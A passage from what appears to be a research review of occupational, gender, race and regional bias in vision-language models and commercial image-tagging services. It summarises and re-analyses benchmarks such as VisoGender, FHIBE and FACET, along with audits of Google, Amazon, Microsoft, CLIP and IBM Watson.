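1. The model receives a picture and two captions, such as "the doctor and her patient" and "the doctor and his patient".
2. A contrastive model scores how well each caption matches the picture. For a captioning model, the researchers compare the probabilities of "her" and "his", as described earlier.
3. The researchers calculate how often the model prefers the right pronoun for men ($RA_m$) and for women ($RA_f$) in each occupation $o$.
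4. The difference is the resolution bias, $\Delta(o) = RA_m(o) - RA_f(o)$. A negative value means that the model does better with women.

The table gives accuracy, with the resolution bias in brackets:

| Model | One person | Two people of the same gender | Two people of different genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | 92% (−14 points) | 79% (−18 points) | 36% (−35 points) |
| GIT (2022) | 96% (−7 points) | 97% (−7 points) | 48% (−47 points) |
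| BLIP-2 (2023) | 92% (−9 points) | 93% (+6 points) | 60% (+9 points) |

When a picture shows a woman and a man, the model has to identify which of them is the professional, such as the doctor. CLIP was right 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. That figure is an average of about 54% for women professionals and 19% for men. When the picture showed a male doctor with a female patient, CLIP chose "her" about four times in five. It seems to have responded to the presence of a woman without matching each person to their role. The 35-point gap between women and men therefore reflects a failure to interpret the scene and is not a measure of stereotyping.

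The captions also supply the occupation, so the test measures how a model infers gender rather than occupation. A model can pass by choosing "her" for a woman doctor and still label the same woman a nurse when it has to name the job. BLIP-2's results look like a stereotype, because it tended to do better with men in occupations that have fewer women in the United States, such as engineering. CLIP's results showed no such pattern.

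A second test is closer to image search. The model receives a neutral caption, such as "the doctor and their patient", and ranks pictures in which half the doctors are women. The score is men's share of the top ten pictures minus women's share. CLIP averaged 0.16, which corresponds to 5.8 men and 4.2 women, and the other five contrastive models averaged between 0.00 and 0.15. Hall and colleagues conclude that all six favour men, but scores varied so much between occupations that an average below about 0.1 could easily be chance. CLIP's bias towards men is probably real, although the same model did better with "her" than with "his" in the first test, so the direction of a model's bias can depend on the task.

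VisoGender is too small to support strong conclusions about any single occupation. Each occupation has five pictures of women alone and five of men alone, so one mistake changes a group's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Like FACET, it also leaves out some of the jobs most dominated by one gender. Hall and colleagues dropped plumbers, for example, because they could not find five usable pictures of a woman plumber with a male client.

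### Photographs from people who agreed to be tested on

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) describes Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, along with details such as hairstyle and what they were doing in the picture. Neither FACET nor VisoGender includes information reported by the people pictured. FHIBE's participants gave informed consent, received a median payment of 12 times the local minimum wage, and can withdraw their pictures at any time.

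Because participants gave their own pronouns, the researchers could check whether models misgender people. CLIP often misgendered people whose hair did not fit the stereotype, such as people who use "he" and have long hair. BLIP-2's error rate was five times as high for people who use "she" as for people who use "he".

The researchers also asked BLIP-2 a neutral question about each person's occupation. Some answers were harmless, such as "teacher". Others were "prostitute", "drug dealer" and "thief", which followed stereotypes about gender and ancestry. The researchers also asked what crime the person had committed, although nothing in the pictures could justify an answer. BLIP-2 gave toxic answers to this question more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use the pronoun "he".

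These results show that a model can attach degrading labels to ordinary snapshots, which a test with a fixed list of respectable jobs would not reveal. They can't be used to estimate how often BLIP-2 would give no answer, because the researchers tried several wordings and kept those that produced the fewest empty replies. The models were also old when the paper came out. CLIP dates from 2021, and the version of BLIP-2 tested, which uses a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, dates from early 2023.

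The attributes that Xiang and colleagues describe do not include the participants' occupations, so the researchers could compare BLIP-2's answers between groups but could not mark an answer such as "teacher" right or wrong. Many of the pictures probably also give no clue to the person's job, because the instructions asked participants for variety in clothing, places and poses, not for pictures of people at work.

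Collecting pictures this way is expensive. Xiang and colleagues spent about $308,500 on 28,703 pictures and kept 10,318 of them. They spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total comes to roughly $74 for each picture kept, not including the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

Self-reporting also allowed people to send in somebody else's photographs and claim to be the person shown. They had a reason to do so because the companies that recruited participants paid more for groups that were hard to find. The researchers removed 3,848 suspicious pictures, then searched by hand for a sample of 400 of the remaining participants and found pictures of 14 (3.5%) online.

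### The same detector, opposite results

Both FACET and FHIBE include tests of person detection, in which a program draws a box around each person it finds. A person the program misses will not receive an occupation label. On FACET, Gustafson and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN, a detector from 2015, did slightly worse as skin tone got darker, with average recall falling from 75.5% for the lightest shade to 72.6% for the darkest. On FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues found that detectors did better for people with darker skin.

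The researchers looked for the cause by checking which features of a picture predicted a detector's mistakes. One such feature for Faster R-CNN was the number of visible keypoints, which are marked places on the body such as the elbows and ankles. The detector did worse when much of the body was hidden. Among the FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body, its performance did not differ significantly between skin tones. This suggests that most of the gap came from how much of the person was visible, although a real difference is also harder to detect in a smaller set of pictures.

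FHIBE also sorts skin into six types instead of FACET's ten shades, and its subjects tend to stand near the centre of the picture. Still, the disagreement between the two collections is a reason for caution about occupation labels. If photographs of male nurses tend to show only a face while those of female nurses show the whole uniform, a classifier will recognise the women as nurses more often, even if it ignores gender. FACET's annotators recorded whether the face and torso were visible, so researchers could check whether the 12.9-point gap for nurses remains when they compare only pictures that show the uniform.

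### Hiding objects and blurring backgrounds

In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues tested whether the rest of a picture gives away the gender of the person in it. On FACET, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time, a classifier that received only a list of the objects in the picture guessed gender correctly 70.6% of the time. A classifier that saw only the background was right 62.1% of the time, and one that saw only blurry patches of colour was right 57.0% of the time. A classifier that received only brightness did no better than random guessing.

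Next, they altered the pictures without changing the person. They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, blurred the background, or shifted the colours or brightness. People who looked at the altered pictures still agreed with the original gender labels at least 99.5% of the time. The researchers then measured the bias of each model again and calculated how far the score had moved:

$$\Delta = 100 \times \left|\frac{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{altered}}}{M_{\text{original}}}\right|$$

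For generative models, the score was the difference between men and women in how often the model answered "yes" to questions about personality, skills and suitability for jobs. With FACET's pictures, blurring the background changed the score of Qwen2-VL (2024) by 104% to 178%. Hirota and colleagues conclude that existing tests largely measure models' reactions to the surroundings rather than gender bias.

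The percentages look less dramatic next to the scores themselves, which are in *Supplementary Material for Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*. The table gives them for FACET's pictures, in percentage points. A positive score means more "yes" answers for men:

| Model | Original pictures | 30% of objects hidden | Strongest blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.81 |
| EAGLE | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
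| mPLUG-Owl3 | −0.72 | −0.28 | −1.10 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | −1.62 | −0.73 | −1.81 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | −1.70 | −1.47 | −2.13 |

Qwen2-VL's 178% change is a rise from 0.65 to 1.81 points. The researchers also report that hiding objects turned Qwen2-VL from the least biased model into the second most biased. But it had ranked as least biased by only 0.03 points, and only because they had left out InternVL-2.5, whose score was too close to zero for a percentage change to be meaningful.

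The scores are so small partly because they average over 81 questions, 40 of them about occupations. If a model outputs "yes" more often for women on questions about nursing and more often for men on questions about manual labour, the two differences cancel. A model can therefore score near zero despite large gaps for individual jobs, which is why Gustafson and colleagues report each class separately.

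The results for contrastive models are easier to interpret. The researchers searched equal numbers of pictures of women and men with neutral texts and looked at the top 1,000 results. For the 2021 version of CLIP, the more common gender made up about 59% of the results from FACET. Hiding 10% of the objects lowered this share to about 57%. In Phase, another collection, the strongest blur raised it from 60% to 65%. Changing the surroundings therefore affected the measured bias, but CLIP's results stayed lopsided after every change.

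The researchers call these features "spurious", but the word does not suit occupations very well. An object such as a stethoscope or a background such as a hospital ward is good evidence of a person's job, so it is reasonable for a model's confidence that someone is a nurse to fall when the ward is removed. Hirota and colleagues accept that removing everything that correlates with gender would also remove useful evidence, and they don't think anyone can build a collection free of such correlations.

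They recommend that researchers publish each bias score together with its sensitivity to changes in the picture. They also suggest combining the two as

$$\beta = \text{bias} \times (1 + \alpha\Delta)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much sensitivity counts. In their example, one model has a bias of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 10%, and another has a bias of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 50%. They consider the first more reliably unbiased. Under their formula, however, it gets the better score only if $\alpha$ is greater than 2, so the ranking depends on a number that the researcher picks. Publishing the two figures separately seems better.

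### When the annotators are wrong

All these scores treat the annotators' label as the truth. FACET counts someone as a nurse if their caption contained a suitable word and the annotators accepted them as a nurse. VisoGender counts someone as a doctor if the researchers found their picture and accepted it as showing a doctor. Many of these people could be models posing for stock photographs. Nobody asked the people in the pictures what their jobs were, and hospital patients and staff often mistake women physicians for nurses even in person.

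Such mistakes can distort a benchmark's scores. Suppose that, among the 100 people in scrubs, the annotators mislabel 8 of the 16 women physicians as nurses, roughly the rate among patients in the survey by Goldstein and colleagues, and label everybody else correctly. The benchmark now contains 60 women labelled "nurse", of whom 52 really are nurses. A model that labels everyone correctly by reading their badges will label 52 of the 60 "nurse", for a recall of 87%. Its recall for men nurses will be 100%, so the benchmark will show a 13-point gender disparity even though the model made no mistakes.

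A model that copies the annotators' mistakes will score better because it matches every label. Its measured disparity will be zero for both nurses and physicians, even though it mislabels half of the women physicians and none of the men. Models that learn from web captions could easily share the annotators' assumptions, so this is a real risk.

FACET's second class would prevent some of these errors, since an annotator who was unsure about a woman in scrubs could choose both labels, but it would not help when the woman looked to the annotators like a typical nurse. There is no good estimate of how many of FACET's occupation labels are wrong, because nobody has identified the people in the photographs, so the labels can't be checked against their actual jobs. A modest number of errors probably wouldn't eliminate the largest gaps, such as the 78.2% of women doctors whom the larger CLIP model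 labelled "nurse", but it might eliminate gaps of a few points.

One alternative is to ask questions that can be scored without knowing the person's job. *FairLens* (2026) tests whether models make unsupported judgements about people from pictures of their faces, and counts declining to answer as correct when the evidence is insufficient. This suits a face against a plain background, but not a photograph of someone at work, where there is a right answer and a user may need it.

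A hospital could supply the photographs that the benchmarks lack by inviting its nurses and physicians to pose in the same scrubs on the same wards, under FHIBE's rules on consent and payment. The hospital knows which job each person holds, and researchers could use its records to settle the question of fraud. A few hundred people of each gender in each job would be enough to detect a gap of 13 points. The researchers could also photograph everyone with and without a badge.

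## Comparisons across countries and languages

People who do the same job can dress differently in different countries, and the share of women among them can differ too. Either difference could cause a classifier that learned to recognize a job from one country's pictures to fail elsewhere. Researchers have mostly studied differences in appearance, and mostly with objects. One of their few tests of a social role used pictures of bridegrooms.

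### Bridegrooms from Hyderabad

Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, estimated where the pictures in two large collections came from. They used text and web addresses to work out the country, which succeeded for about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images and for a smaller share of ImageNet. Among the pictures they could place, two countries with more than a third of the world's people hardly appeared:

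| Country | Open Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 32% | 45% |
| India | 2% | 2.1% |
| China | 1% | 1% |

The researchers then tested two classifiers of the same design, Inception V3, one trained on each collection. They asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms from a community they identified with. They also gathered web pictures from 15 countries. For each picture they recorded the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label:

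$$\ell = \log p(\text{bridegroom} \mid \text{picture})$$

A probability of 90% gives a score of −0.1, and a probability of 1% gives −4.6.

Both classifiers gave the Hyderabad pictures much lower scores than the standard test pictures. The ImageNet classifier tended to label them "chain mail", and sometimes "cloth", "academic gown" or "vestment". In the 15-country test, the Open Images classifier gave high scores to most grooms from the United States and Australia, while its scores for grooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan ranged widely.

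The bridegroom is a clear case because the role exists everywhere and is easy to see at a wedding. A low score therefore can't be blamed on the role being invisible, as it might be for an accountant. Gender can't explain the gap either, since a bridegroom is a man in all these countries. The clothing does vary, however. Crowd workers gave "bridegroom" a perfect imageability score, but workers in Ohio and Hyderabad would probably picture different outfits.

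Skin colour and setting also vary, so clothing may not be the whole explanation. In every picture the researchers checked, a heat map highlighted the groom's face, even though most of the wrong labels were for things people wear. This may be because some South Asian grooms wear a sehra, a veil of beads or flowers that hangs over the face and could look like chain mail. The paper does not mention this, and the heat maps may simply have highlighted the wrong area.

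Shankar and colleagues plotted the scores but did not report how many grooms each classifier mislabelled, so the size of the gap is unclear. They also selected the pictures from the 15 countries partly by using another classifier. The true gap is larger if that classifier missed many Pakistani grooms, because the hardest pictures never entered the test, and smaller if it labelled other Pakistani men as grooms. The researchers also looked at jobs, including butcher, greengrocer and police officer, and found similar scores across countries for some categories.

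In 2018, Google used wedding photos to explain why it was holding a competition for less biased image classifiers. Google Research's *Introducing the Inclusive Images Competition* showed that a classifier trained on Open Images failed to apply wedding labels properly to weddings from different parts of the world.

Newer models seem to recognise the occasion better. *Zero-Shot Captioning for Cultural Heritage* (2026) tested captioning models on traditional Indonesian clothing. BLIP, a model from 2022, described an East Javanese couple as a man and woman in traditional Javanese wedding costume. For a couple from Aceh, a general-purpose captioner identified Indonesian wedding clothes but not the region, while a version adapted to Indonesian dress named the groom's outfit and headgear. None of the captions describes the clothes as armour, but these are selected examples and don't give an error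 rate.

A model that can recognise weddings may still treat those from different regions unequally. In *From Local Concepts to Universals* (2024), the first ten results of a CLIP search for "marriage" were mostly pictures from Europe and the Americas.

### Half the pictures from three countries

The image collections that developers use today are far larger than ImageNet, but their images are still unevenly spread across countries. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied three of these collections, including the English part of Re-LAION, a cleaned version of a LAION collection. They chose 20 common things, such as houses, roads and flags, and took up to a million captions for each. A language model picked out any place names, looked them up in a geographical database and assigned a country. A separate classifier removed pictures that did not show the thing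 named.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the pictures whose location could be identified, while Africa accounted for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). Shares also varied with caption language, and South America's was 26.4% in Re-LAION's Spanish captions.

This seems to conflict with the count by Girrbach and colleagues, who found that about as many pictures of people had captions naming India as the United States. They studied an older collection and used different methods. Basu and colleagues would assign a caption that mentions only Boston to the United States, and American captions may often leave out the country. Pictures of people may also come from different places than pictures of houses. None of the 20 things is a person or a job, and the nearest is "wedding dress". More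 than half of Re-LAION's captions also gave no clue to the location, so the origin of most of the pictures is unknown.

### The same job with a different workforce

The gender makeup of stereotyped occupations also varies between countries. According to OECD health statistics, women make up about a quarter of doctors in Japan and South Korea and about three-quarters in Latvia and Estonia. Women are close to nine in ten primary school teachers in the United States but about two-thirds in Japan. In a 2019 World Health Organization analysis of 104 countries, women were 28% of physicians and 65% of nurses in the organization's African region, compared with 53% and 84% in its European region.

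A model that matches the US workforce will therefore not match others. The 100 people in scrubs have a gender mix close to that of the United States, and the rule that outputs "nurse" for 76% of women and 25% of men reproduces it exactly. The table keeps that rule, along with the 60 nurses and 40 physicians, but changes the gender mix to the WHO's regional figures:

| Gender mix | Women among real physicians | Women among those labelled "physician" | Women among real nurses | Women among those labelled "nurse" |
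|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 40% | 87% | 87% |
| WHO European region | 53% | 44% | 84% | 89% |
| WHO African region | 28% | 24% | 65% | 76% |

The same rule now exaggerates the stereotype in both regions. Auditors would find that it matched the workforce in Chicago but amplified bias in Paris and Nairobi.

The mix of workers also affects who gets mislabelled. Labelling every woman a nurse and every man a physician is right for 76 people in the original example, 69 with the European mix and 68 with the African mix. With the European mix, about 21 of the 31 errors are female physicians labelled "nurse". With the African mix, about 21 of the 32 errors are male nurses labelled "physician". An audit that checks only for mislabelled female physicians would miss most of the errors with the African mix.

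Comparing recall across countries avoids the effect of each country's gender mix, but differences in clothing could still cause a gap.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared models' guesses about faceless workers only with US labour statistics, and this choice also affects their results. For preschool teachers, the choice of country has little effect on their conclusion that models lean "male", because most preschool teachers are women almost everywhere. The choice would matter more for physicians, since "female" is a poor guess in Japan and a good one in Latvia.

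In *Gender Bias in Multimodal Models*, Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) compared gender bias in CLIP across nine regions. They searched Google for "man" and "woman" in local languages, using internet addresses in each region, and kept 70 pictures per word and region. They then used CLIP to measure the similarity between these pictures and ten occupations, five associated with men (such as mechanic and architect) and five with women (such as midwife and teacher). They concluded that gender bias was lowest for Europe and North America, which also score well on an index of gender equality.

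The numbers do not support this for North America. For each region, Mandal and colleagues added the scores for all ten jobs and took the difference between men and women. A model that linked men strongly with mechanics and women equally strongly with midwives would get a difference of zero. A measure of stereotyping should instead compare the two kinds of job:

$$S = (m_M - m_F) - (w_M - w_F)$$

Here $m_M$ and $m_F$ are the scores of men's pictures with typically male and typically female jobs, and $w_M$ and $w_F$ are the same for women's pictures. Recalculating from their published scores changes the order:

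| Region | Published difference | Stereotyping, $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| North America | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| East Asia | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| South Asia | 0.09 | 0.15 |

North America now has the highest score of the nine regions, barely above South Asia. This ranking is not reliable either, because the differences are small and the pictures show men and women in general, not people at work. But there is no longer evidence that CLIP's job stereotypes are weakest for pictures from the most equal countries.

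Mandal and colleagues also used CLIP to answer "Who is the terrorist?" about a picture of two women. A heat map highlighted the woman in a headscarf more strongly. The question implies that somebody is a terrorist, which encourages a biased answer. However, *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* also describes a model that relied on clothing, in this case a turban, to choose an occupation.

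### Training only on English captions

Many developers keep only pictures with English captions. To measure the effect, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, trained versions of the contrastive model SigLIP on 10 billion picture-text pairs each. One version used only pictures with English captions. Another used pictures with captions in any language, translated into English, so that the main difference was where the pictures came from. They trained each version three times and averaged the accuracy:

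| Test | English captions only | All captions, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Household items worldwide (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Everyday objects from six regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |

Pouget and colleagues compared a model trained only on pictures with English captions with one trained on all the pictures. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for Toronto's CN Tower. Its accuracy on household items was 62.4% for the richest homes and 29.9% for the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on all the pictures narrowed the gap to 27.4 points. Yet the English-only model did better on ImageNet, the test that developers most often report. ImageNet's pictures are mostly Western, so a developer who relied on it would have a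 reason to keep training only on English captions. Pouget and colleagues avoided this trade-off by training on all the pictures first and then briefly on those with English captions.

None of these tests covers how classifiers label a person's job, and neither does the best-known earlier comparison, *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019). It found that commercial services were 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on household items from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Landmarks gained the most from worldwide pictures, probably because each exists in only one place. Such pictures may also help more with a groom's outfit, which varies from place to place, than with a surgeon's scrubs, which vary less, but this is a guess.

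There is little direct evidence on whether current models recognise nurses, teachers or chefs equally well in different countries. Tests that include people tend to concern customs. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (2024) covers rituals, clothing and other topics in 11 countries, and models did worst on Ethiopia. *GIVL* (2023) comes closer to occupations, because it lists servants among the categories that look different outside the West. Its model, trained to be more inclusive, scored 5 to 8% higher than the older VinVL on non-Western pictures, but that figure covers all categories. FHIBE includes people from 81 countries but does not record their occupations.

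### Asking in another language

*See It from My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models do better on Western images than on East Asian ones, and whether asking in Chinese narrows the gap. The tasks covered household objects, questions about pictures and the emotions in paintings. The researchers divided each model's score on Western examples by its score on East Asian ones. More than 90% of these ratios were above 1, meaning that the model did better on the Western examples. Asking in Chinese lowered the ratio in only 15 of 30 comparisons.

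They then built one model around Llama 2, a language model trained mostly on English text, and another around Baichuan 2, which was trained on a balanced mix of English and Chinese. They asked both models questions in Chinese about two sets of pictures, one mostly from North America and Europe and the other from China. The Llama 2 version had a ratio of 1.50 and the Baichuan 2 version 1.17. Asking in Chinese therefore helped more when the language model had been trained on more Chinese text. Both models were small, and the test did not cover occupations.

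Contrastive models can classify the same image differently when the labels are translated. In *Assessing Multilingual Fairness in Pre-trained Multimodal Representations*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2021) tested a multilingual CLIP on 10,940 faces with labels in eight languages. The average gap in gender accuracy between women and men ranged from 0.7 points in Russian to 3.2 in French. Accuracy on age labels varied far more. The model correctly labelled 5.8% of infants in English and 91.6% in Japanese, although the labels contained the same numbers. Accuracy on job titles might also depend on the language, since it does for labels as simple as these.

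Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested three multilingual models for bias in ten languages, using labels about crime and character. They report that languages with grammatical gender made bias worse, but their text and tables disagree. For NLLB-CLIP in English, the text gives a gender gap of 2.58 for crime labels, while the tables give 0.07. The M-CLIP table shows a smaller average gap in the three gendered languages than in the three without grammatical gender. The claim about grammatical gender needs checking before anyone applies it to occupations.

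*LinguaMark* (Raval, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven generative models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, with questions in 11 languages about 625 news pictures. A fifth of the questions concerned occupation. Across all topics, the bias score was 10.4% in English, 16.5% in Urdu and 21.1% in Tamil. Occupation ranked third of the five topics, after gender and age, but the paper does not break down the occupation results by language. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and if it is less accurate in Tamil than in English, its mistakes could explain some of the difference. A model from the same GPT family also received the best bias score.

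Many languages mark gender in job titles. The evidence on how this affects images comes mainly from image generators. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2024) found that German prompts produced a different gender mix from English ones because German uses the masculine form as the default. In *Beyond Content* (2025), prompts such as "der Arzt" (the physician) produced male-looking faces more than 80% of the time. Prompts with the gender star, a newer spelling that combines the masculine and feminine forms (as in "Jurist*in" for a lawyer), tended to produce at least as many female faces as male ones. According to the 2024 paper, the gender star may overcorrect.

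This problem would arise in a classifier's label list. Suppose a German user gives a multilingual CLIP two labels, "Arzt" (doctor, masculine) and "Krankenschwester", the traditional word for a female nurse. A picture of a woman in scrubs fits both jobs equally well, but "Krankenschwester" gains 0.01 in similarity because it matches her gender. With the temperature of 0.01 used earlier, the model gives "Krankenschwester" a probability of 73%. A man in the same scrubs would get "Arzt" with the same probability. This would happen even if the model had learned no link between gender and either job, because the labels themselves pair each job with a gender. If the user lists both forms of both titles and adds up the probabilities for each job, each job gets 50% for either person.

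## Audits of commercial image tagging and AI assistants

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller companies sell image labelling as an online service. A customer sends a picture and receives a list of labels, usually with a confidence score for each. Outsiders cannot retrain these models or inspect their internals, but they can submit pictures of people whose gender, race or job they know and compare the labels. The audits described here date from 2018 to 2021, so their figures are out of date, but their methods would still work on current services.

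### Portraits of people with the same job

Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, tested Google Cloud Vision on two sets of pictures. The first was the official portraits of members of the 115th US Congress, which suit a test of occupation labels because everyone in them has the same job, wears business clothes and looks at the camera. The second was 198,170 pictures that the same politicians posted on Twitter between January 2017 and June 2018. Crowd workers checked a sample of 9,250 of the Twitter pictures.

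| Result from Google Cloud Vision | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the person in an official portrait | 75.5% | 85.8% |
| Detected the women or men whom crowd workers saw in tweeted pictures | 25.8% | 45.3% |
| Labels for body and physical traits, per portrait | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Labels for occupation, per portrait | 3.0 | 4.7 |

The label counts are estimates adjusted for race, age and political party. "Television presenter" was the only occupation that Google gave more often to women. It gave "spokesperson", "military officer" and "white collar worker" more often to men. Google also labelled some of the women "girl", while men received "gentleman".

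Google still gave women about three occupation labels each. Clothing could also explain some of the gap. No congresswoman wore a necktie, and a tie may raise the score for "businessperson" regardless of the wearer's gender. The researchers did not adjust for clothing, and separating its effect from that of gender would require matched pictures like those Fraser and Kiritchenko used.

### How a correct label can be biased

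Google's labels for the portrait of Representative Lucille Roybal-Allard included "smiling", "black hair" and "television presenter". She was a member of Congress, so "television presenter" is wrong, but "black hair" is accurate. Dozens of labels could be accurate for any portrait, and a service returns only a few. For Senator Steve Daines, Google returned "official", "businessperson" and "spokesperson". "Official" would have been just as accurate for Roybal-Allard, and a hair colour label would have been accurate for nearly every man in Congress.

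Nobody could detect this bias from Roybal-Allard's portrait alone, because it lies in which true labels the service selects. Schwemmer and colleagues therefore compare how often women and men receive a label when it is true of both. An unbiased service would satisfy

$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{true of the picture, woman}) = P(\text{label} \mid \text{true of the picture, man})$$

Equal recall can apply to anything visible in a picture, not just occupations. It requires a tagger to label a feature equally often in women and men who have it. Google's tagger gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and very few of the men. In a count of people with visible hair, women were only 1.1 times as likely as men to have it, so real differences in hair cannot explain the gap.

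The gap is even clearer for smiles. Google labelled more than 90% of the women and fewer than 25% of the men as smiling, while the researchers counted smiles on 91% and 86%. If Google gave the label only to people the researchers also counted as smiling, its recall was at least 99% for women and at most 29% for men. Schwemmer and colleagues advise against using this label because people disagree about what counts as a smile. Their warning is fair, but borderline cases can't easily explain such a wide gap. Even if half of the men's smiles were too doubtful to count, recall for the rest would be at most 58%.

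Crowd workers checked the accuracy of Google's labels. Each worker saw a tweeted picture with five possible labels, some from Google and some taken at random from other pictures. Workers mostly accepted Google's labels and rejected the random ones, and they agreed more often with labels with higher confidence scores. A customer who ran only this check would conclude that the service worked well and would miss the bias.

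The researchers found similar patterns in two other services. Amazon Rekognition applied the labels "attorney" and "executive" to men, and "girl", "teen" and "kid" to women, although nobody in the portraits was younger than 34. Microsoft Azure Computer Vision was less accurate overall, and it labeled portraits of some women "cake" and "kitchen" when the portraits contained neither.

### Effects on research

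Social scientists use these services because they are fast. Schwemmer and colleagues cite a comparison in which a service labelled 1,818 pictures in under five minutes, while a human coder needed nearly 35 hours. But the bias can carry over into the research. Google labelled about 5% of the pictures tweeted by congresswomen "girl", compared with 1.5% of those tweeted by congressmen. Because Google also used "girl" for adult women, congresswomen may just have posted more pictures of themselves, but a researcher could wrongly conclude that they posted more pictures of children.

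Schwemmer and colleagues conclude that Google's labels were too biased to show how women and men in politics differ in the pictures they post. They also describe an earlier study of legislators' pictures that avoided the problem by leaving out all women and members of ethnic minorities. Leaving women out would keep the service's treatment of them from distorting the results, but the study could then not be used to draw conclusions about women.

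### Nannies and mobsters

In *Evaluating CLIP*, OpenAI researchers Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) repeated the Congress test on CLIP. Unlike outsiders testing the commercial services, they could choose the label list and see labels with very low scores. They used one list of 300 occupations and another that combined all the labels Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the portraits. They kept every label whose probability passed a threshold of either 4% or 0.5%, rather than only CLIP's top answer.

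At a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both women and men included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. CLIP's probabilities add up to 100%, so the average for a list of 300 labels is 0.33%, and a label can pass the lower threshold with only 1.5 times the average probability. Up to 200 labels could pass it for a single picture, compared with 25 at 4%. A user who saw only CLIP's top label would probably never see "nanny", but a search program that ranks pictures by their similarity to "nanny" might put congresswomen above congressmen.

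With the combined list, CLIP gave hair labels such as "blonde" mostly to women, and "executive" and "doctor" mostly to men. The only four occupations it gave more often to women were "judge" and three names for much the same job, "newscaster", "television presenter" and "newsreader".

On this list, "executive" and "military person" did not appear for women at a threshold of 4%, but they appeared for both genders at 0.5%. A threshold can turn a small difference in scores into a label that only one gender receives. If, hypothetically, CLIP gave "executive" a probability of 5% for a typical man and 3% for a typical woman, a 4% threshold would give the label only to the man, and a 0.5% threshold would give it to both. With the temperature of 0.01 used earlier and the other labels' scores unchanged, those two probabilities would correspond to a difference in similarity of only about 0.005.

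Some gaps remained at the lower threshold. The labels that most distinguished men shifted to clothing, such as "suit" and "tie", while the descriptive labels used for women were still uncommon for men. The list of labels may have contributed to this. Google had not returned "bald" or "short hair" for the portraits, so unless Amazon or Microsoft had, CLIP could not assign these labels, even though both describe many men.

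In another test, OpenAI researchers had CLIP label 10,000 faces from FairFace, using a list that combined race and gender labels with seven others, including "thief", "criminal" and "animal". According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, CLIP gave 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9 one of the crime or animal labels. When the researchers added the label "child" without changing the model, this fell to 4.3%. An occupation list that lacks a suitable label for someone may likewise lead the model to assign a worse one.

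CLIP may also have labelled members of Congress "lawmaker" partly because it recognised them. Agarwal and colleagues found that it picked the right name for 59.2% of celebrity pictures when given 100 names to choose from, and politicians' official portraits appear widely online with captions that state their job. If CLIP did rely on recognition, it would do worse with a local councillor in the same clothes.

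### Everyone in a grey T-shirt

Photos of members of Congress differ in clothes, hair and background. *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms* (Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues, 2019) removed most of these differences by using 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, a collection made for psychology research in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and has a neutral expression. The researchers sent the portraits to six services: Amazon Rekognition, Clarifai, Google Cloud Vision, Imagga, Microsoft Computer Vision and IBM Watson.

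The portraits contain no evidence of anyone's job, yet Watson gave 34% of them at least one occupation or role label, such as "actor", "scientist", "official" or "woman orator". Clarifai did so for 7%. Kyriakou and colleagues write that no other service inferred occupations, but Imagga labelled a woman in one of their own examples a "model".

They fitted a statistical model to test whether Watson's occupation labels depended on race and gender. Converting its coefficients back into percentages gives the share of each group that received such a label:

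| | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 47% | 43% | 31% |
| Men | 31% | 3% | 42% | 47% |

Watson gave an occupation label to only about 3 of the 93 Black men, compared with nearly half of the Black women and white men. Analyzing gender or race alone would have hidden most of this gap because, by the same figures, Watson gave such labels to 38% of women and 29% of men, and to 39% of white people and 32% of everyone else. Schwemmer and colleagues found no substantial effect of race in Google's labels for the Congress portraits, but they compared only white people with everyone else, which could hide a pattern like Watson's.

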